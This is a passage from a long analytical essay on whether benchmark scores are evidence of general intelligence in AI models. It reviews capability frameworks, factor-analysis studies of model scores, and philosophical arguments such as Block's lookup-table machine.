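How the scores are combined has an even larger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which its weakest parts hold back. An ordinary average fits this comparison poorly, because strength in one ability can make up for a complete lack of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero on storing memories. That seems too harsh for a system that could do so much. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can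 mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's weaknesses in vision and memory are therefore poor evidence about current models. Even newer scores would not show that the abilities are structured the same way in models as in people. The CHC model describes how people differ from one another, and its divisions between abilities may not match how models differ.

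### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework is meant to solve some of these problems before anyone calculates a score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones together.

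The evidence for this list is broader than the correlations behind the CHC model. It includes laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking. Burnell and colleagues say that the list's connection to general intelligence in AI is still a hypothesis. They expect that some aspects of human thinking will not matter for artificial systems and that these systems will have abilities people lack.

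They also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what to count. They do not treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still measure it. They avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term systems, a distinction that reflects how human brains work and may not apply to AI. In the CHC-based definition, speed and the three kinds of memory together account for 40 of the 100 points.

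Under the framework, test questions should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, some easy for people and some hard. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests as the AI systems, with the same instructions, ways of answering and tools.

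A test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and people will use the system with those tools.

The result would be a profile showing what percentage of the human sample the system beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty would have a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the people in the lower half vary from one faculty to another. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 in people and scores followed a normal distribution, only one adult in eleven would be below the median on all ten, so a system just above every median would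 beat only those people on all ten.

By the same calculation, only one adult in eleven would be above the median on every faculty, so the standard requires unusual breadth.

These rules would make it much more reasonable to expect similar results on new questions, which is hard to justify for public exam questions. They would also replace improvised human baselines with a proper one. They would not show how a system reaches its answers, because the framework deliberately covers only what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

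The framework is still a plan. Its three profiles are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are insufficient to produce real ones. To help fill the gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition in March with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Scales that predict success on new questions

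Researchers can also justify a list of abilities by showing that it predicts which questions models will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) do this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, using a method called ADeLe that rates how much each question demands of a model on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, since a model may have memorised a common question or made a mistake somewhere in a long one.

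Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with written descriptions and examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 text benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is complete agreement). The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

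These profiles can explain results that otherwise seem contradictory. GSM8K and OlymMATH are both meant to test mathematical reasoning, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model got 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school problems, and only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, which contains competition problems. The model's abilities on the scales for the three most relevant kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels from 0 to 2, while a typical hard OlymMATH question requires about 4, and sometimes 5.

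ADeLe also overcomes the objection that there is no agreed population of machines, because a question's difficulty comes from the written scale. Adding or removing other models therefore does not change a model's score. José Hernández-Orallo, who raised the objection with Dowe in 2012, is one of ADeLe's authors.

ADeLe's list of abilities combines work on human psychology, animal minds and AI. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues say that some human concepts, such as working memory and processing speed, reveal little about AI systems. Those two account for 20 of the 100 points in the CHC-based definition of AGI. The better argument for ADeLe's list is its predictive success. Zhou and colleagues report that smaller sets of scales and two alternative ways of classifying questions predicted less well.

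To test prediction, they trained a program for each language model on the demand ratings of some questions and whether the model had answered them correctly. The program then estimated the model's chance of success on other questions. They measured the program's accuracy with AUROC. Given one random question the model got right and one it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a higher chance of success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

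The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the program had not seen, and 0.75 for new benchmarks. The estimated chances were off by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also trained a much larger language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on new tasks (0.79).

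*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, states that the method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions. Accuracy can be high even when the predictions don't distinguish the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be 84.3% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

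ADeLe also gives some evidence that knowledge and reasoning are distinct abilities in models. Desai and colleagues found no such distinction in the benchmark rankings they analysed. In ADeLe, larger models had more knowledge, while training models to reason at length raised their scores in logic and mathematics, even in small models. If one ability produced both sets of scores, they should have risen together.

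Zhou and colleagues checked whether 20 existing benchmarks, including exams, measure the abilities their designers name. The first condition was that a benchmark's demands on those abilities be high enough on average and vary widely. The second was that its demands on all other abilities be low. None of the 20 met both conditions. MMLU-Pro's designers, for example, say it tests knowledge and reasoning, but it met the first condition only for knowledge of applied science. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a benchmark made up entirely of very hard reasoning questions would fail because its demands vary too little. It would still test reasoning, but it would be poor at finding a weaker model's limit.

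This is the most direct answer so far to the complaint that validation evidence for models is missing, because the scores predict results on tests that were not used to produce them. But prediction does not prove that the labels are right, since a model might fail questions rated high for logical reasoning because of something else those questions share. The drop from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks also suggests that some of the program's success depends on features of particular tests.

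The evidence does not yet cover images. Zhou and colleagues tested only language models on text questions, and Microsoft describes multimodal systems as a future extension. A visual version would need scales for abilities such as judging distance or following a line through a diagram, and evidence that ratings on those scales predict which visual questions a model will get right.

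## Whether model scores share a general factor, and what that shows

ADeLe gives each model 18 scores, but one score might describe it nearly as well. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a model's result on one exam is good evidence of how it compares with other models on many other tests. This is a serious objection to the view that benchmark scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, because psychologists rely on the same correlation between tests to estimate *g* in people.

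### Factor studies of language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard listed 3,862 models in March 2024, but the researchers removed near-duplicates. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, specialist knowledge and common sense, nine of them from different parts of MMLU. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81.

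By Spearman's equation, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on a test with this loading is probably about 1.6 above average on the factor, with a typical error of 0.59. For the human test with a loading of 0.6, the estimate was 1.2, with a typical error of 0.8. On these figures, one benchmark predicts a model's general standing better than one test predicts a person's.

Some of the difference comes from the tests. The typical test in the study had about 300 questions, and models do not get tired, so chance had little effect on the scores. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, and none measured spatial ability, memory or speed. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so similar content probably does not explain the whole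 difference.

Other studies have found equally strong factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models from 26 organizations on 163 tasks under the same conditions. In the resulting dataset, WILD, one factor explained almost 70% of the variation.

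Krakauer tested whether the factor changes over time, using the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. On four text benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure fell to 80% for seven models from the next six months, and to 64% for four later ones. Krakauer links the fall to models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, which improved more at hard mathematics and science than at recalling facts.

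Four models are too few to support this conclusion, as Krakauer acknowledges. If four models take two unrelated tests, the squared correlation between the scores averages 1/3 by chance. With four unrelated tests, correlations of that size make the first component explain at least half of the variation on average. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, instead of separating them into periods, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

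A larger and newer sample also shows a strong factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the analysis. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component explained 79% of the variation in scores.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor or component |
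|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| Krakauer, all periods together | 22 | 4 | 93% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods differ. A principal component usually gives a higher figure than a factor because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test.

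### Predicting results from a few questions

If models differ mainly in one respect, a few questions should be enough to predict their scores on many tests. Krumdick and colleagues tried this with WILD. They picked 55 of the 65 models at random and used their answers to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it required. For each of the other ten models, a program then chose questions one at a time, based on the model's earlier answers, and predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks without seeing any of its answers to those tasks. After only 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

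This result strongly supports the objection. MMMU-Pro has more than a hundred times as many questions, so a full benchmark should be easily long enough to place a model on a general scale, provided its questions are varied enough.

However, the program already had the first 55 models' results on the 112 tasks, so it could learn how hard each task was and what kind of model did well on it. An employer who wants to know how a model will handle a new kind of work has no such results. The tasks were also mostly short, with definite answers, and Krumdick and colleagues caution that longer work, such as planning over many steps, may require abilities their questions do not cover. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis, although a small check on one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave similar results.

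A single ability also did not fully account for the results. Up to three factors passed the researchers' test for being stronger than chance, and predictions were generally better when they used several abilities instead of one, especially when the questions came from many tasks.

### The shortage of evidence on images

These figures come almost entirely from text. Haznitrama and colleagues left MMMU-Pro out of their factor analysis. Zhu also left it out, because too few models had a score on it and including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. M3GIA uses images, but its claim that a general factor has emerged rests on 24 models and a faulty comparison. Xiong and colleagues found that tasks with different labels on MMBench and BLINK correlated as strongly as tasks with the same label. A general factor would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible.

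Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten multimodal models on tasks adapted from psychology, and their results are a reason for caution. Models' average scores across all these tasks correlated strongly (0.86) with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. But their accuracy on Raven's matrices shown as pictures had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09). The second estimate comes from ten models at most, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

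In another task, the models searched boxes for hidden tokens and had to avoid reopening boxes they had already ruled out. On the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text, so it could evidently do the search. A general factor found in text benchmarks would not have predicted such a large difference, so it is not a safe basis for inferring visual ability from an exam score.

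### How correlations arise without a general ability

A strong general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. In Godfrey Thomson's theory, it appears because tests draw on overlapping samples of small mental processes. Suppose the mind has 1,000 elements, such as particular facts, habits and simple operations. People differ on each element, and a person who is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random half of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those 500.

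Any two tests will share about 250 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500, and the part that two tests have in common has a variance of 250. Therefore:

correlation between two tests = 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5

For a set of ten such tests, the share of variation explained by the first principal component is:

(1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 55%

The 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and the nine 0.5s are its correlations with the other tests. The result is within the 40% to 60% range that psychologists find in people. Yet only about one of the 1,000 elements will appear in all ten tests, since each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. If every test drew on 73% of the elements instead of half, the average correlation would be 0.73, which is what Ilić and Gignac found for models. A language model learns a huge number of facts and patterns in training, so Thomson's theory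 may fit models at least as well as it fits people.

The theory known as mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by the way abilities grow. Reading widely helps a child to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to understand difficult books. In a much simplified version, each ability ends up at its own starting value plus 0.3 times the other ability:

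reading = starting value for reading + 0.3 × reasoning

reasoning = starting value for reasoning + 0.3 × reading

If the two starting values vary equally and are unrelated, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. The correlation comes entirely from each ability helping the other. Something similar could happen in a language model if learning one skill in training makes another easier to learn.

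Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. They proposed that many tests require some of the same mental processes, such as controlling attention, along with others needed for only one kind of test. For models, comparable processes might be keeping track of a long question or following instructions about the answer format. A model that is bad at either will lose marks on many benchmarks, whatever their subject.

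Krakauer notes that all three theories accept *g* as a statistical factor but reject it as a cause. Under these theories, *g* is just as useful for predicting scores on similar tests. In Thomson's example, someone who does well on one test will probably do better than average on the next. The theories' predictions differ from Spearman's for tasks unlike any in the battery. A single capacity for reasoning should also help with unfamiliar problems if it causes the scores, whereas success that comes from many separate elements will carry over only to tasks that use the same ones.

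### Size, release date and shared origins

Language models differ in size far more than human brains do, and this alone could make their scores on different tests correlate. Suppose two separate abilities each correlate at 0.8 with model size and are otherwise unrelated. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. In the sample analysed by Ilić and Gignac, the number of parameters accounted for about 25% of the variation in the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

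Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a closer link with size in data on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They separated each score into a general factor and a part specific to the benchmark. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with size, whoever had submitted the model. After controlling for this factor, they found that size made almost no difference to the parts specific to two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, but still raised the part specific to MMLU-Pro. This suggests that larger models have an extra advantage in knowledge.

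The structured capabilities model, from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate size from ability. It combines two approaches that researchers had used apart. Ordinary factor analysis allows for errors of measurement but ignores size, so the ability it finds may be little more than a stand-in for the number of parameters. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, do the reverse. The new model includes both steps:

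ability = effect of size + everything else that affects ability

score = loading × ability + error

On results from the same public leaderboard, the method did not produce the dominant factor that ordinary factor analysis had found. It also fitted the data better, after allowing for the complexity of each statistical model. But the AI models' size did not account for all the agreement between tests. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from these data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, whereas it would have fallen to about zero if size were the only thing the tests shared.

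Release date has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu used release date instead of size, which companies seldom publish for leading models, and found that it explained about half of the variation in the main factor. In Krakauer's data, removing the trend over time from five benchmarks lowered the share of variation explained by the first component from 90% to 77%. So a strong general factor remains among models of the same age, though this estimate comes from only 19 models.

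Models also share ancestry and training data, since most developers use overlapping collections of internet text. Identical data could not explain why some models do better than others, but a model with more or cleaner data may gain on many unrelated tests at once. Public leaderboards also contain many modified copies of models, which make a sample look larger than it is but do not seem to create the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, and keeping only one configuration of each model strengthened the main factor in Zhu's data.

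Whether size and date are confounds depends on the question. Among children aged 5 to 15, age would produce strong correlations between tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning. A psychologist who wanted to compare children of the same age would remove its effect, but older children really are better at all three. Likewise, a larger model may really be more able, but the correlation between size and scores doesn't show whether it has more of one general ability or more of many separate ones.

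### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, because it may reflect achievement, meaning the knowledge and skill a model has gained from training. In earlier work with Eva Szodorai, Gignac defined artificial intelligence as a system's greatest capacity to complete a new standardized task. Exam questions on law, medicine and mathematics may not be new to a model trained on large amounts of text about these subjects, even if their exact wording was not in its training data.

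Krakauer describes the study as concluding that the factor is achievement, but Ilić and Gignac leave open whether it is achievement or intelligence. In favour of intelligence, they point out that AI researchers know not to train models on the tests, so models may partly meet the second, stricter level of Detterman's challenge. Against this, models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations and make mistakes that people of fairly low ability would avoid.

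The tests were not suited to settling the matter. Ilić and Gignac expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, in line with the CHC model, but that structure did not fit. Besides the general factor, they found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. Two of the three tests chosen for fluid reasoning were sets of mathematics problems. The third, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. It correlated at only 0.45 with one of the mathematics tests, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which also involves completing sentences and had been classed as a reading test.

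Factor analysis of exam scores could not settle whether the exams measure a model's intelligence or its achievement, because a battery of school achievement tests also produces a strong general factor. In people, that factor is so closely linked to *g* that it hardly matters which of the two an exam measures, since people who reason well usually learn more from the same schooling. Models have not all learned from the same training data, and a developer can raise a model's achievement by adding more. Results on tasks that no one could have trained for, such as the first results on a new version of ARC-AGI, would be better evidence of intelligence.

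### When two tests of validity disagree

A strong first factor can also hide smaller differences that are still useful for prediction. Zhu examined whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that the eight more academic or technical ones do not. In one, GDPval, judges compare the quality of professional documents and other work products. The other three cover computer tasks done with typed commands, banking procedures, and customer service with software tools.

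In the structural test, Zhu checked whether a separate factor lay behind the four work benchmarks. Each factor's strength was measured by its eigenvalue, the amount of variation it explains, where 1 equals the variation in one test. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of 12, or the 79% in the table. A second factor needed at least 1.57 to count as more than chance, but it reached only 0.91. Adjusting for release date did not change the result, so by this test the work benchmarks did not measure a distinct ability.

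For the predictive test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors calculated from the same 11 explained about 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and it also appeared on the academic and technical benchmarks. By this test, a single general ability does not fully account for the scores.

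Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. With only 96 configurations, a second factor must be fairly strong to stand out from chance, whereas a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The failure to find a second factor is therefore weak evidence that only one ability exists. The predictive result held for the two linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for two methods based on decision trees.

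The 77% figure gives some support to judging models by a single index. It does not show that exam scores alone predict performance at work, because three of the 11 benchmarks used for each prediction were work benchmarks. Zhu says that hiding all four work benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu mentions a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and others that found three factors in 29 models, and a later one by Aviya Maimon and others that used a looser rule and found eight in 60 models. Krakauer looked for smaller abilities by removing the first component from five benchmarks and checking how the remainders correlated. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he sees as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But removing the component would by itself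 produce an average of about −0.25, because the remainders of five tests with nearly equal weights must add up to almost zero. The positive correlations are more informative, such as those between hard mathematics and hard science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

### What the factor leaves out about a single model

All these studies analyse differences between models, so they cannot show how much ability any one model has. If every model scored 30 points lower on every visual test, neither the correlations between the tests nor the general factor would change, even though all the models would be much worse at vision.

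Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer, so finding one in models is no evidence that the models are about as capable as people.

The factor is also a poor guide to small differences between the best models. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor after allowing for influences such as who had submitted them. The new ranking was broadly similar to the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. A typical error of 0.59 standard deviations, as in the example based on Ilić and Gignac's loadings, matters little when comparing very weak models with very strong ones, but a great deal when comparing the leading models on MMMU-Pro, which are within three points of each other.

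Haznitrama and colleagues gave their adapted tasks to small groups of people and checked whether the same versions were hard for the models. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human order about as closely as people's orders matched one another. For the other eight models, the order was unrelated to the human one or partly reversed.

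## The case that broad success is good evidence of intelligence

We accept that other people can think without asking for their validated test scores. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a group of four from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, that AI systems deserve the same treatment. They conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. An earlier Noema article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, took the same view. It compared language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although today's computers far exceed it.

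### An argument from accumulating evidence

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. General intelligence then requires breadth, or abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or doing well in those areas. This definition treats intelligence as broad competence, so it does not depend on whether model scores share a general factor. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they see no sharp threshold. People clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however good its arithmetic.

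Proponents reason by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever available explanation would best account for the facts. People infer understanding in one another in the same way. They cannot look inside someone's head to check for it, so they rely on conversation and problem-solving, and no single test is conclusive.

Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The expert tier requires gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged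 that leading models had reached the first two tiers. Johnson also mentions a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

Chen and colleagues could accept the first two of the four premises, since a score records performance on a sample of questions and different processes could produce it. But they think enough varied success can justify the conclusion that a system has general intelligence without separate research to validate each test, just as it does for people.

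How much evidence repeated successes can provide depends on what they have in common. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI systems have general intelligence and pass every exam. Of the other 800, 40 have learned so much exam material that they also pass every exam, while the rest eventually fail one. After enough exams, 240 systems remain, and the probability that a given one has general intelligence is 200 ÷ 240, or 0.83. More exams cannot raise this probability, but a different kind of task can. If all 200 generally intelligent systems can do the task but only 4 of the 40 exam specialists can, the probability rises to 200 ÷ 204, or 0.98. A new tier therefore adds most when it rules out an explanation that the earlier ones left open. Olympiad problems are much harder than conversation, but they are still exam questions with known answers.

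### Patterns, bodies and odd errors

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. As Johnson explains, such models would have to fail on truly new problems, so success on those problems is evidence against the criticism.

In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, some readers objected that models can interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples in their training data, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. Another reader replied that this distinction is hard to apply because inputs to a large network can vary in so many ways that almost every new one lies outside those examples in some respect. He found it more useful to study the procedures inside a model, some of which continue patterns in the input that are new to the model.

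Others object that models lack a world model, an internal representation of their surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances differed, for example if someone tipped a table with a glass on it. In Daily Nous, Ali Hasan points out that this conflicts with John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle imagined a person who produces correct Chinese answers by following rules, without understanding any Chinese. The reply also makes a world model easy to test for, but the test may be too easy to pass, because a system could learn many answers about tipped tables from text.

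Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story finds this hard to reconcile with their definition of general intelligence. If it means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and controlling one's movements is one of them, the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Will Conner adds that many critics care less about having a body than about adapting to feedback from the environment, which Hawking did throughout his life.

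Models also make mistakes that few people would make. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, yet nobody takes these as proof that people lack intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, support this with the example of image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Such an error shows a blind spot, much as an optical illusion does in people.

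Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to successes. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways, so a high score on an IQ test does not justify assuming broad abilities either. Their view helps Chen and colleagues answer the argument that one silly mistake disproves general intelligence, but it also means each further ability needs its own evidence.

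Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. They therefore give very little weight to the amount of training behind a score, which puts them at odds with Chollet. He defines intelligence as efficiency in gaining skills, so on his view the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal.

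### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known argument that behaviour cannot prove intelligence is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and storing in a machine those in which one party always responds sensibly. They might judge what is sensible by what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it searches again using the whole conversation so far.

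The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so even perfect behaviour does not logically entail intelligence.

Chen and colleagues do not need broad success to guarantee intelligence. They are making an inference to the best explanation, so intelligence only has to explain the behaviour better than the alternatives do. Block's machine, which responds by looking up a complete table of answers, was meant to challenge the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. For that purpose it only has to be logically possible, but such a table is a wholly implausible explanation of how any real system works.

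The difficulty is the table's size. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. With that vocabulary, even 20 words require 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the resources such a table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Stuart Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) reaches the conclusion in its title by calculating how long a test such a machine could pass within physical limits.

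Block anticipated the problem and suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting it to the 850 words of Basic English. Even that vocabulary allows 850¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹³, sequences of 100 words. The largest language model that Desai and colleagues tested, with 685 billion parameters, could hold only a tiny fraction of such a table. If it responds sensibly to conversations it has never seen, it must be computing at least part of its answers.

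This argument from size fails for a published exam, because a lookup table for MMMU-Pro would need only one entry for each of its 1,730 questions and would fit easily on a phone. The argument therefore supports inferring intelligence from success in open-ended conversation or on new problems far more than from success on a fixed benchmark.

Block extended his argument to vision by imagining Martians whose eyes send the brain pictures of black and white dots. The number of such pictures is finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. But even a grid of 20 by 20 dots can form 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, different pictures, and no real system could store them all. It could still match a new picture to a similar stored one, or ignore the picture and answer from the text of the question.

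Ruling out a complete table also doesn't rule out a partial one. Block proposed a hybrid machine with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist. The program looked for key words, and might respond to a sentence containing "father" by asking what else came to mind about the user's father. Such a hybrid might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and misread things. A modern language model is far more capable, but it too may store some answers and work out others, in proportions that vary from task to task.

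Block gives another example that fits models trained on human writing. A man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own skill because the moves come from the grandmasters. Block thought a machine would be unlike Jones, and have intelligence of its own, if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems.

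### Published replies

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, accepts inference to the best explanation but rejects the comparison with people. He argues in Daily Nous that the inference has to use all the evidence, including what produced the behaviour. A quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Likewise, a good answer from a person without a phone comes from a human brain, whereas a language model's answer comes from a system that engineers trained to produce such answers.

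In Bayesian terms, Maudlin's point is that misleading successes are more common among systems built to succeed. This reply is the most damaging, because Chen and colleagues could accept it without giving up their method. It weakens the evidence from any behaviour that developers have trained for. Success is still some evidence, though, and the reply has much less force for tasks that nobody knew how to do.

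In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) disputes the claim that intelligence is the best explanation of broad success. He argues that nobody has another explanation of human thought, but engineers already know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text from statistical patterns. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain a model's behaviour without assuming that the model understands anything.

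In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) respond to this kind of argument in general. They argue that calling models "just next-token predictors" needs further justification. Knowing that a model predicts text does not explain why it can complete one proof and not another. Vannacci also asks for behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. By that standard, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

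Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects both the definition and the method. He thinks the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence, and too broad because a good imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to tell gold from pyrite. Feser also denies that there are two explanations to compare. He says computers can produce only an illusion of intelligence, just as the stage magicians Penn and Teller can produce only illusions with their methods, which is why nobody considers whether they do real magic.

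Feser's point about the definition is fair, since listing tasks does not explain what makes performing them intelligent. In his comparison with magicians, he assumes that a computer's methods can never amount to understanding, which Chen and colleagues dispute. If he is right, no result could be evidence of intelligence in a computer, so his argument gives no reason to trust exams less than other evidence.

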